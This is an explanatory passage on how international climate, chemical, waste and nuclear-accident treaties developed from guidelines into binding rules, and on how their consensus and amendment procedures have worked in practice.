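Japan and Russia declined new targets. The remaining countries, mostly European, took on targets for 2013 to 2020 under the Doha Amendment, adopted on 8 December 2012. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the protocol's parties, or 144 states, most of which had no target and little reason to hurry. It entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered, so for eight years governments worked towards targets that were not yet binding under international law. The European Union comfortably beat its own target, which it had written into EU legislation. The parties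 have set no targets under the protocol for the years after 2020.

### What is binding in the Paris Agreement

In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to adopt a successor to Kyoto, and a group of leaders settled for a political accord. The next year's conference in Cancún turned much of that accord into a non-binding decision. Both developed and developing countries made their own pledges, and the parties quantified the convention's vague objective as a 2°C limit on warming.

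In 2011 the parties agreed in Durban to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" that would apply to all of them. They adopted the result, the Paris Agreement, on 12 December 2015. It is a treaty, but the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) explains that it is not a protocol under article 17 of the convention. The agreement's goal is to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

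Each party writes its own emissions plan, called a nationally determined contribution. The table separates the agreement's binding procedures from the targets parties set themselves, and gives the Court's interpretation of each.

| Subject | Wording | What the Court found |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and submitting a plan, with a new one every five years | "shall" | Binding; a party that fails to do so breaches the agreement |
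| Taking domestic measures aimed at the plan's targets | "shall" | Binding, but the duty is to make best efforts |
| Making each plan stronger than the last and as ambitious as possible | "will" | Sets a standard that limits each party's discretion |
| Achieving the targets in the plan | "intends to achieve" | No guarantee required |
| Absolute, economy-wide targets for developed countries | "should" | An expectation that developed countries will lead |

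The word "should" in the last row was a late change from "shall" in the final Paris draft. The American delegation objected to "shall" because a binding duty to adopt such targets would probably have required a Senate vote. The Senate would almost certainly have rejected the agreement, but President Obama joined on his own authority, using the Senate's approval of the 1992 convention as part of his legal basis.

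The Paris Agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption. Like the Kyoto Protocol, it needed 55 parties and 55% of emissions to take effect, but the Paris threshold counted global emissions, and China and the United States had both joined.

### How the Court read the general duties

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice to set out what international law requires of states on climate change. The Court delivered its opinion on 23 July 2025. Some states had argued that governments deliberately made the climate treaties undemanding and, in places, non-binding.

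The Court disagreed, holding that the commitments in article 4 of the 1992 convention are legally binding, largely because the text uses "shall". Some are obligations of result, so a state that publishes no emissions inventory, for example, is in breach. Others are obligations of conduct, under which a state must use all the means at its disposal but is not in breach if it still falls short. The Court added that adopting a climate policy "as a mere formality" would not satisfy the duty to adopt one. The opinion did not make the 1990 aim a binding target, but it gave the surrounding duties more force than many governments had assumed.

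The Court also found that plans under the Paris Agreement must, taken together, be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. It relied on two decisions of the parties, from Glasgow in 2021 and Dubai in 2023, in which governments had resolved to pursue that limit. The Court treated these decisions as agreements about what the treaty means, so 1.5°C became the "primary temperature goal" without an amendment. Non-binding commitments can therefore also gain legal effect through interpretation, since judges may later use a conference decision that creates no new duty to interpret an existing one.

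The advisory opinion is not itself binding, and the 1.5°C test is hard to apply to a single country. If the world's plans add up to too much warming, under the Court's reasoning each country's share of the excess depends on its past emissions, level of development and circumstances. The Court did not settle how large that share is for a country such as Brazil or Japan.

### Did Kyoto and Paris cut emissions?

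Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in a 2016 review of the final accounts that all 36 countries that took part fully in Kyoto's first period complied. Only nine emitted more than their targets allowed and had to use credits or allowances from elsewhere. Together the countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but the researchers attributed 2.2 billion of this to "hot air", the surplus allowances that former communist countries held because their economies had shrunk.

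To measure the protocol's own effect, researchers have to estimate what the same countries would have emitted without it. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr compared 40 countries between 1995 and 2007. Countries that were already cutting emissions might have been more willing to accept targets, so the economists used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would commit to Kyoto. Membership indicates a willingness to join treaties but shouldn't affect emissions directly. They estimated that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions by about 7%. But the committed countries' carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods, did not fall, apparently because emissions had shifted to factories elsewhere.

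Nada Maamoun also estimated a reduction of about 7% in 2019, comparing countries with targets to an artificial control built from data on countries without them. Two years earlier, Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler had used a similar method on individual large emitters and found very little evidence of any reduction. Overall, the effect seems to have been a reduction of up to 7% at home, some of it offset abroad.

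The Paris Agreement is harder to evaluate because almost every country joined, which leaves no comparison group, so officials compare forecasts instead. Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, credited the agreement with helping to lower projected warming this century from almost 5°C to 2.6°C, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. His starting figure is high. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that regularly updates its estimates, put warming under existing policies at 3.6°C in December 2015 and about 2.6°C a decade later. Solar panels and batteries also became far cheaper over those years, and nobody has convincingly shown how much of the improvement is due to the agreement.

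Global emissions have kept rising, apart from a drop in 2020 during the pandemic. In their first collective review, in 2023, the parties recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions by 43% between 2019 and 2030, and that they were not on track.

### The voting rule nobody adopted

The parties to the climate convention have never agreed on how to vote. Their draft rules of procedure include a rule on majorities, but Saudi Arabia and other oil producers have blocked it since the first conference in 1995, as Super's *Por que a COP31 terminou sem acordo?* recounts. The parties apply the rest of the draft at each conference and make decisions by consensus. They have no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which a majority can adopt and which bind every party.

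The president of the conference judges whether consensus exists, so one state's objection does not always block a decision. At Cancún in 2010, the conference's Mexican president declared the decisions adopted over Bolivia's objection. A president cannot easily override a large group of states.

At the conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, governments could not agree on the main political text. The European Union, Britain, Panama and several Pacific islands rejected the draft because it did not mention fossil fuels directly, while a bloc led by Saudi Arabia and supported by Russia and India opposed any direct mention. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weaknesses. Their publisher, the Third World Network,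 is an advocacy group that often criticizes rich countries. The conference did adopt decisions on other subjects, including finance and adaptation.

Panama had called for decisions by simple majority. Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who ran the negotiations, said in reply to the general complaint about consensus that "you also need consensus to change consensus". This is true of the rules of procedure, but article 15 of the convention offers a possible way around it, since it lets the parties adopt an amendment by a three-quarters majority if all efforts at consensus fail. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 to use article 15 to write a voting rule into the convention. But an amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the oil producers could have declined. Chatterjee and Kung report that the Antalya conference postponed the question of decision-making to the next session.

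### The American withdrawals

The United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement entered into force, so the exit took effect only in November 2020. The country rejoined under President Biden within months. President Trump's second notice took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

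On 7 January 2026 he also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which no country had left before. The Senate had approved that treaty without opposition. In AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the institutions the country was leaving as wasteful, badly run or a threat to American sovereignty. The government gave formal notice on 27 February 2026. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, and the country remains a party until then, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

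The immediate practical change may be small. Just Security notes that the United States had already stopped attending key meetings and failed to submit its mandatory emissions report in 2025. A later president could rejoin the convention 90 days after depositing the necessary document, and the Paris Agreement 30 days after depositing another. The article argues that the Senate's 1992 consent would still suffice, though others may dispute this.

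A state that leaves the treaties still has obligations. The Court found that customary law requires all states to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate. A state outside the treaties that does not cooperate in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies meet those duties. No court can readily force the United States to comply.

### Did the framework delay action?

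Fifteen and a half years passed between the Rio summit and the day the first Kyoto targets took effect, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 40% in that time. Critics of the framework approach can therefore argue that the convention let governments claim progress while postponing the important decisions.

Defenders reply that no stricter treaty was available. The United States would not accept even a stabilisation target in 1992, and in 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against a treaty like Kyoto. An alternative was for a smaller group of countries to go ahead without the United States. That is roughly what happened under Kyoto, and the studies above suggest the effect was modest.

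The reply is convincing about the missing target, but less so about the convention's design. The drafters based the list of countries with heavier duties on the world as it was in 1992, and the parties could not add a country without its approval. China became the largest emitter in the 2000s without a target, which made it harder to persuade American senators. The drafters also left the voting rule to a later meeting, where the governments with most to lose from majority decisions could block it. A framework treaty can leave its targets for later and still settle how its members will decide on them.

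## Hazardous waste and pesticide rules that began as guidelines

Governments first wrote detailed rules for trade in hazardous chemicals and waste as voluntary guidelines and later made them binding, whereas in the ozone and climate treaties they accepted a general framework before negotiating precise duties. The main rule in both chemicals and waste is prior informed consent, which means that the government of an importing country learns about a hazardous import and decides whether to accept it before it arrives. The Rotterdam Convention applies this rule to pesticides and industrial chemicals, with one decision for each chemical, while the Basel Convention applies it to waste, with decisions on particular shipments.

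### A pesticide code without consent

In the 1970s and 1980s, companies in industrialised countries could legally export pesticides that their own governments had banned. Many of the countries that bought them had no office to test or register pesticides. In November 1985 the members of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) responded by adopting the voluntary *International code of conduct on the distribution and use of pesticides*. The code covers testing, labels, advertising, storage and exports. Under article 9, a government that bans or severely restricts a pesticide should notify other countries. If its companies still export the pesticide, the government should also send information at the time of the first shipment.

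Importing countries therefore got a warning, but exporting countries did not have to respect a refusal. Earlier drafts had required the importing country's consent, which exporting governments and pesticide makers opposed. The code's introduction argues that an exporting government cannot judge whether a pesticide suits another country's pests and climate. That is a good argument against a general export ban, but it supports a consent rule, because such a rule leaves the decision to the importing country.

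FAO's members decided in October 1982 to draft the code, before the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. The political scientist Hough says the disaster inspired the code. It came too late to prompt the decision to draft one, but it may have made governments more willing to adopt the text.

### What the voluntary years supplied

UNEP's Governing Council adopted the London Guidelines in June 1987. They covered industrial chemicals as well as pesticides but, like FAO's pesticide code, at first provided only for exchanging information. Developing countries and campaigners kept asking for a prior informed consent procedure, and in 1989 UNEP and FAO added one to both texts.

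UNEP's *London Guidelines for the Exchange of Information on Chemicals in International Trade* (1989) sets out the procedure. A UNEP office, the International Register of Potentially Toxic Chemicals, collected notices of national bans on chemicals and sent participating countries a guidance document on each chemical's hazards, uses and alternatives. Each country had a "designated national authority" that was to reply within 90 days on a standard form. The authority could permit imports, with or without conditions, prohibit them, or ask for more time or help. The register passed the replies to exporting governments, which were to inform their companies.

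The register's first list of chemicals started with those that ten or more countries had banned or severely restricted. If five to nine countries had done so, an informal consultation was first held to check that the national measures met the definitions.

By the time the Rotterdam Convention replaced the voluntary system, governments had already used that system's contacts, forms and list of chemicals. Negotiators included the 27 chemicals then on the voluntary list in the treaty. According to the convention's official history, over 170 countries had designated about 265 national authorities before it entered into force.

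### Why governments still wanted a treaty

The guidelines "expected" exporting countries to respect an importer's decision, but a company that ignored a refusal broke no law unless its own country had made the procedure compulsory. The European Community did so in 1992 with a regulation that applied the non-binding procedure "on a mandatory basis" (European Commission, 2001). A country that refused a chemical could then rely on European law to stop a German exporter, but had no such assurance about exporters outside the Community.

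Some experts wanted a treaty almost from the start. *International Regulation and Control of the Production and Use of Chemicals* (Micklitz, 1992) proposed a convention. The article was based on a report Micklitz had given to a UNEP expert group in October 1990, 17 months after UNEP added the consent procedure. Agenda 21, from the 1992 Earth Summit, mentioned binding rules only as a possibility, although the official history credits the summit with calling for a binding instrument by 2000.

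FAO and UNEP authorised negotiations in 1994 and 1995. The talks ran from March 1996 to March 1998 and finished two years before the deadline. Governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998 and applied its new procedure voluntarily until the convention entered into force on 24 February 2004.

The negotiators did more than replace "should" with "shall", as a comparison of the guidelines with the text of the Rotterdam Convention shows.

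| Subject | London Guidelines (1989) | Rotterdam Convention (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a chemical after the first list | A ban or severe restriction in one country could be enough | Notices from two regions, an expert committee's recommendation and consensus among the parties |
| Time for an importing country to reply | 90 days | Nine months |
| If it does not reply | No export without explicit consent, unless its government has registered or allowed the chemical | Similar, but past use without a ban also permits export, and the restriction lasts one year |
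| Duty of exporting countries | "Expected" to respect the importer's decision | Must make their exporters comply within six months |

The treaty is clearly stricter only in the last row. The longer deadline may have been realistic, because many national authorities had few staff. But the change in the first row gave every government a veto over the list, which none had held when the list was voluntary. Governments probably wanted more control over the list once it created legal duties.

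Krueger (2000), in *Information in International Environmental Governance*, compared the two versions and found that the treaty's procedure made information exchange clearer and more transparent. Because the convention was not yet in force and governments were still following its text voluntarily, this improvement must have come from better drafting rather than legal force.

Economists have estimated that when an exporting country ratified the Rotterdam Convention, flows of the affected chemicals from OECD to non-OECD countries fell by about 7%. The treaty gives countries a choice and does not aim to reduce trade as such, so a small fall doesn't mean that it failed. Enforcement is a clearer weakness. Boston University's *The Effectiveness of Global Chemicals Treaties* discusses research that documented both legal and illegal exports of listed chemicals.

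Most of the FAO code never became treaty law. The Rotterdam Convention made the subject of article 9 binding, but the standards on testing, advertising and protective clothing remained voluntary. FAO has since revised the code several times, and the fourth version, the *International Code of Conduct on Pesticide Management*, still covers these subjects.

### How carbosulfan reached the list

Under the binding procedure, a listing begins when countries in at least two regions notify the secretariat that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical. For the insecticide carbosulfan, for example, the notices came from the European Union and a group of West African countries. The Chemical Review Committee, made up of government-appointed experts, then checked the notices against the treaty's criteria, prepared a guidance document and recommended listing.

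The parties to the Rotterdam Convention failed to agree on listing the pesticide carbosulfan at four conferences between 2017 and 2023. In Geneva on 6 May 2025, they added it to Annex III, the list of chemicals subject to the convention's procedure. All parties supported the listing, according to *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that reports on UN environmental talks. The decision took effect for all parties on 22 October 2025 without ratification.

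Each party has nine months to reply after the secretariat sends out the guidance document. If Kenya, for example, consents to imports of carbosulfan, the trade continues. If it refuses, the secretariat tells the other parties, and within six months exporting parties must stop their companies from shipping it to Kenya. Kenya must also refuse imports from all other countries and stop any production for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to protect a local manufacturer.

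### Chrysotile and the consensus rule

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is the only type still in wide commercial use, mostly in cement roofing and pipes. The World Health Organization classifies all types of asbestos as causes of cancer. In 2006 the parties to the Rotterdam Convention agreed that chrysotile met the criteria for listing in Annex III, but they have never listed it. Article 22 requires consensus for any addition to the annex, so a single government can stop a listing even after accepting that the criteria are met.

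Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam spoke against listing chrysotile asbestos in 2011 (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada, which then exported asbestos, dropped its opposition in 2012 and later banned the material. But Russia, the largest producer, joined the convention in 2011 and became one of the main opponents. A handful of countries blocked the listing again in 2017 (Chemistry World, *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*). Six parties opposed it at the latest conference, in Geneva from 28 April to 9 May 2025.

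Listing chrysotile in Annex III would require exporters to respect the decisions of countries that refuse it, but would not ban it. Producers fear that buyers would treat the list as a blacklist, and some developing countries have a similar worry about pesticides. Voluntary guidelines under the FAO code use Annex III listing as one criterion for calling a pesticide "highly hazardous", and in 2025 Brazil said that private certification bodies use that label to ban products. Observers at the conference replied that the major certifiers already treated the unlisted chemicals under discussion as hazardous. If they are right, blocking a listing does little to protect a pesticide's sales to certified farms, but still denies importing countries the legal right to have exporters respect their refusals.

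The same conference listed one other product, a concentrated form of the insecticide fenthion, ten years after the parties had agreed that it met the criteria. It failed to list eight more, including mercury and the weedkiller paraquat. Some opponents questioned whether particular chemicals met the criteria, and others argued that separate treaties on mercury and ozone already dealt with the problem.

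Supporters of listing have tried to get around the veto. In 2023 they proposed a new annex for chemicals that the parties had failed to list. The consent procedure would apply to those chemicals among countries that ratified the annex. Creating an annex takes a three-quarters majority rather than consensus, and the proposal narrowly failed. Kazakhstan, by contrast, suggested in 2025 that the parties could drop an item after three conferences without a decision, but later withdrew the idea. Chrysotile is on the agenda again for the next conference, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin says is tentatively due to open in Panama City on 19 April 2027.

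### From the Cairo Guidelines to the Basel Convention

The first global rules on waste exports were also voluntary. UNEP's Governing Council approved the Cairo Guidelines on hazardous waste in June 1987, at the same session as the first London Guidelines. They already included a consent rule, under which a country should not let hazardous waste leave until the importing state had received notice and agreed. The council also accepted a proposal by Switzerland and Hungary at that session to start work on a binding convention.

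The most notorious dumping cases became public in 1988. That January, the crew of the *Khian Sea*, a ship carrying incinerator ash from Philadelphia, left thousands of tonnes of it on a beach in Haiti after describing it as fertiliser. A few months later, Nigerians discovered that Italian traders had stored thousands of drums of toxic waste in a yard in the port of Koko. *Advocating for Ratification of the Basel Ban Amendment*, by IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, presents such cases as the reason governments acted. These two cases increased the pressure on negotiators, but governments had already asked for the treaty. By contrast, the Chernobyl accident led governments to turn nuclear guidelines into treaties within months.

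Governments adopted the Basel Convention in March 1989, and it entered into force in May 1992. A shipment may not leave the exporting state until the importing state has consented in writing, so a failure to reply counts as a refusal. A shipment without consent is illegal traffic, which parties must treat as a crime. The exporting state must normally take the waste back. Parties may not trade hazardous waste with countries outside the convention unless they have a separate agreement with comparable safeguards.

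Many African governments wanted a complete ban instead. They pointed out that consent gives little protection if a country lacks the staff to assess a shipment, or if an official takes a bribe to approve it. In 1991 African states adopted their own treaty, the Bamako Convention, which bans imports of hazardous waste into Africa.

### Technical guidelines beside the binding rules

The parties to the Basel Convention still write non-binding guidelines. The convention requires parties to manage waste in an "environmentally sound" way but defines this only in general terms. Its technical guidelines explain how to meet this requirement for particular kinds of waste, such as plastics, tyres and batteries. The guidelines also help countries write national laws, according to *Making Visible the Invisible*, a press release from the joint secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm (BRS) conventions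 on chemicals and waste.

The convention and its annexes determine whether the exporter of a container of broken computers needs consent. The guidelines help customs officers tell used equipment from waste and explain how recyclers can dismantle the computers safely. Unlike ignoring a consent requirement, departing from the guidelines does not automatically breach the treaty, though a country that does so may have to explain why its own method is sound.

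The parties can also extend the binding rules by amending the annexes through a simplified procedure, which gives them six months to object, according to a notice from the Government of San Marino (2025). In May 2019 they used this procedure to make many kinds of plastic waste subject to consent from January 2021. They added all electronic waste in 2022. In both cases they were developing technical guidelines for the same waste at the same time.

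### A ban that took 24 years

The parties had a much harder time with the Ban Amendment, which they adopted in September 1995 to replace their disputed 1994 decision. It prohibits OECD members, EU members and Liechtenstein from sending hazardous waste to countries outside this group for disposal or recycling.

Article 17 of the Basel Convention requires an amendment to be ratified by three-quarters of the parties "who accepted" it, and governments disagreed for years about which parties this meant. Down To Earth's *Basel Ban Amendment becomes law* attributes the Ban Amendment's long delay to uncertainty over how to read the convention. Countries kept joining, and if the rule referred to the current membership, each new party could raise the number of ratifications required. In 2011 the parties agreed that the rule referred to the countries that had been members in 1995.

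Croatia's ratification in September 2019 met the threshold (Basel Convention, *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts*, 2019), and the ban took effect on 5 December. If the rule had required three-quarters of the current membership, the ban would still not be in force, because the convention had 191 parties by 2025 and only 104 of the 144 ratifications it would have needed.

The dispute does not explain everything, since many of the countries that the ban would restrict never wanted it. Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* noted in 2019 that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Mexico had not ratified it. The amendment therefore did not oblige them to stop exporting hazardous waste to poor countries, as the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* confirms.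 The European Union had applied the ban through its own law since 1998, so the amendment's entry into force mainly gave international backing to what European exporters already had to do.

### The liability protocol that never took effect

In December 1999, after six years of negotiation, the parties adopted a protocol on who pays when a waste shipment causes damage. The exporter would normally be liable without proof of fault until the disposal company took over the waste, and both would need insurance or another financial guarantee.

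The protocol requires only 20 ratifications, far fewer than the Ban Amendment needed, but it is still not in force. The UN Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage Resulting from Transboundary Movements* lists 13 signatories and 12 parties. Colombia is the only signatory that has ratified. The other signatories include Denmark, Finland, France, Hungary, Luxembourg, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which all signed in 2000.

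The other 11 parties, mostly African and Middle Eastern states such as Ghana, Ethiopia and Yemen, joined without signing first. The State of Palestine was the last to join, in April 2019, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation for Damage resulting from Transboundary Movements* lists no ratification since. Eight more states could bring the protocol into force, but if none of them were large waste exporters, most of the companies it was meant to hold liable would still be outside its rules.

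## Nuclear accident rules before and after Chernobyl

After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in April 1986, governments turned guidelines into binding treaties in five months, a step that took years for chemicals and waste. They started from two recent sets of guidelines by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body through which governments cooperate on the peaceful use of nuclear energy. The resulting treaties set out what countries must do after an accident. A treaty on preventing accidents took until 1994, and it left out detailed standards.

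### Why governments had settled for guidelines

Before Chernobyl, governments regarded the safety of nuclear power stations as a national matter, though they had long accepted binding international rules for aircraft and ships. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), a collection of articles by nuclear lawyers from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, explains that this was because aircraft and ships cross borders and a power station does not. In the 1960s the IAEA's members worked on a general agreement to help each other in emergencies, but gave up because they thought it unattainable. Only four Nordic countries had such an agreement with the agency.

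The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 revived the idea. In a 1982 questionnaire, 44 of 56 countries told the IAEA that they might not be able to handle a major radiation accident alone. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention that year, but the agency's board instead set up a group of experts to study the options. The prevailing view was that a treaty would take time, so advisory rules should come first and might later form the basis of a treaty. According to *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, most countries in September 1985 still preferred guidelines to legal measures.

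The first set, the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984), offered model terms that two countries could accept before or during an emergency, but did not require any country to request or give help. Under these terms, the country asking for help would direct the work on its own territory, pay for it, and defend the helpers against claims for damage.

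The second set, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), was meant for neighbouring countries. An event was reportable if radioactive material had crossed or might cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance". The guidelines added a more practical test to this vague phrase. Nuclear plants have emergency plans that specify when the operator should alert outside authorities. They also have planning zones around them where people might have to shelter or leave. If the operator raised the alert and the zone extended across a border, the neighbouring country should be told "forthwith". Neighbours should also exchange technical details of their plants beforehand, test their communication lines and hold joint exercises.

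### From the accident to two treaties

The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Soviet experts had helped write the 1985 guidelines. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* notes that the Soviet failure to give prompt notice was partly why most members now wanted binding rules.

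Australia pressed for two agreements in early May. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international safety regime, and a week later the IAEA's board called a meeting of experts to draft the texts. The agency's staff prepared first drafts. Experts from 62 countries began work on 21 July and approved both texts on 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted the conventions at a special conference that ended on 26 September.

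Each convention could enter into force once three states had consented to be bound, which they could do just by signing. Three did so on the first day, and the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) entered into force on 27 October. The Assistance Convention followed on 26 February 1987. Argentina's expert disliked the low threshold and letting a signature alone bind a country. But the low threshold allowed willing governments to start at once, whereas the Kyoto Protocol could not enter into force until Russia ratified it.

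### What the notification treaty kept and lost

The convention covers more accidents and more countries than the guidelines did, but it dropped some of their most practical parts.

| Subject | Guidelines (1985) | Early Notification Convention (1986) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Nuclear facilities | Reactors anywhere, fuel and waste facilities, transport, radioisotopes and power sources in spacecraft |
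| What to report | A possible or actual release across a border that could be of radiological safety significance, with a practical test based on emergency plans | Much the same general definition, without the practical test |
| Whom to tell | Neighbouring countries | All countries that are or may be physically affected, and the IAEA |
| When | "Forthwith" | "Forthwith", with further details "promptly" |
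| Before any accident | Share plant data, plan together and hold exercises | Name a contact point |

The wider reach mattered because Chernobyl was more than 400 kilometres from the nearest foreign country, a distance far greater than any planning zone, so the practical test in the guidelines would not have led the Soviet authorities to warn anyone. The accident did fit the guidelines' general definition, but they were written for neighbours that had agreed on the details beforehand.

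Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted a clearer trigger in the treaty. They proposed that a country should also notify others whenever an accident made it take emergency measures to protect its own population. The Swiss expert pointed out that the wind can change and other countries need time to prepare. Opponents said the proposal went beyond what the board had asked the group to draft. Without such a trigger, the country that has the accident makes the first judgement about whether it is significant abroad. Italy would not join the consensus on this point. The Dutch expert accepted the text on the understanding that an accident requiring extensive protective measures at home would count, but the treaty doesn't state this.

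Argentina's expert complained that the drafters had not fully kept the recommendations on reportable events and joint planning. The drafters had also removed an article requiring affected countries to report the contamination they measured, which would have helped other countries track the radioactive cloud.

Military accidents caused the longest dispute. Article 1 of the treaty covers any reactor "wherever located". The lawyer Berthold Moser, in an article reprinted by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, concludes that this includes military reactors, so an accident on a nuclear submarine can be reportable. For accidents with weapons and for weapons tests, article 3 provides only that states "may" notify. The 1985 guidelines did not mention nuclear weapons, so the treaty was no weaker than the guidelines on this subject, but it fell short of what most delegations wanted.

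Until the day before the experts finished, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons. Article 3 was the compromise, and the nuclear-weapon states offered to report accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntarily. Egypt cited these offers in a declaration it made when ratifying the convention in 1988, which is included in the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2022). India joined the consensus but said the drafts had "congenital defects".

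The Assistance Convention follows its model, the 1984 guidelines, more closely. It repeats their main terms on who directs the help and who is liable, and adds that a country must promptly answer a request, although it may refuse. It is weaker on disputes, because states may opt out of its procedure, whereas under the guidelines either side could insist on arbitration. Luxembourg's expert doubted that his government would sign, because a country that had caused an accident could charge its victims for helping them.

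### Notification in practice

The Early Notification Convention has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's online summary, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Few accidents have tested the convention, with mixed results.

Japan reported the emergency at the Fukushima Daiichi power station to the IAEA on the day it began, 11 March 2011. But in April the plant's operator released more than 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it first.

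In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. No country reported a release. A large group of scientists later traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals and identified Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant as the most likely source, but Russia denied this. The levels in Europe were harmless, so even if the scientists were right, Russia could argue that the release had no safety significance for another state. France's radiation protection institute estimated that an accident of this size in France would have required protective measures within a few kilometres of the site. The trigger that Switzerland wanted in 1986 would therefore probably have covered the release.

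Two years later, an explosion during a Russian weapons test on the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation in a nearby city. American officials suspected a missile with a small reactor. Russia is not known to have notified anyone under the convention, but no dangerous contamination is known to have crossed a border. Neither case proves a breach, because the convention lets the government with the most to hide judge first whether it has to report. An AI incident protocol would have the same problem.

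### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Neither of the 1986 treaties requires anyone to build or run a reactor safely. When Chernobyl exploded, the IAEA already had voluntary safety standards for power plants, made up of five codes of practice and 55 more detailed guides. Its members approved revised codes in 1988 but kept them voluntary. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issues* reports that some states supported compulsory standards, while the United States and others believed these would infringe national sovereignty.

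In 1991 an IAEA conference saw value in a "step by step approach to a framework convention". Experts drafted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in seven meetings between May 1992 and February 1994. Some governments wanted it to cover the whole nuclear industry, including waste, but the negotiators limited it to civil power plants on land. They adopted it on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996. By March 2005 every country with an operating nuclear power plant had joined.

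The convention requires its parties to have nuclear safety laws, a regulator, enough money and trained staff, and emergency plans. They must also assess the safety of each plant and take appropriate steps on its location, design and operation. The convention doesn't specify how high a sea wall must be or how long a plant must be able to cool its reactor without outside power. The parties use the IAEA's much more detailed standards in their reviews, but those standards remain voluntary.

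Those reviews take place at meetings held at least every three years. Some months beforehand, each country submits a report on how it carries out its duties, and the others send written questions. A French regulator might ask why Canada considers an older plant safe against floods. At the meeting, the countries split into groups, where each country presents its report, answers questions and hears where the others see good practice or remaining problems. Its next report should cover those problems. The parties then adopt a public summary by consensus, but the discussions stay confidential and there is no penalty for a poor report.

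The drafters called the Convention on Nuclear Safety an "incentive convention" because it relies on the parties' common interest in safety. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA present evidence that it worked better than critics had expected. About three times as many delegates attended the second meeting in 2002 as the first in 1999, and many countries began publishing their reports and their answers to questions.

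Fukushima gives reason to doubt how critical the reviews were. In April 2005 the parties concluded that every country at the meeting complied with the convention. Article 8 requires countries to effectively separate their nuclear regulator from bodies that promote nuclear power, but Japan's regulator was part of one such body, the economy ministry. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later named collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator as a cause of the disaster. Japan did not create a more independent regulator until 2012.

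### How the Swiss amendment became a declaration

After Fukushima, IAEA members agreed on a non-binding action plan and revised the rules for national reports. Switzerland proposed amending the convention itself to require countries to design and build nuclear plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened anyway, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. The same objectives would guide improvements at existing plants.

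This text was short, but complying with it could have been expensive. Much of the world's nuclear power came from reactors designed in the 1960s and 1970s, and their owners might have had to add filters, stronger buildings or new cooling systems.

In April 2014 the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference. The United States and Russia were among those that opposed it. The United States argued that ratification would take years and leave countries with different obligations. Article 32 required the conference to seek consensus first. Failing that, it could adopt an amendment only with the votes of two-thirds of all the parties, present or not, which meant around 52 of about 77. The amendment would then have needed about 58 ratifications to take effect.

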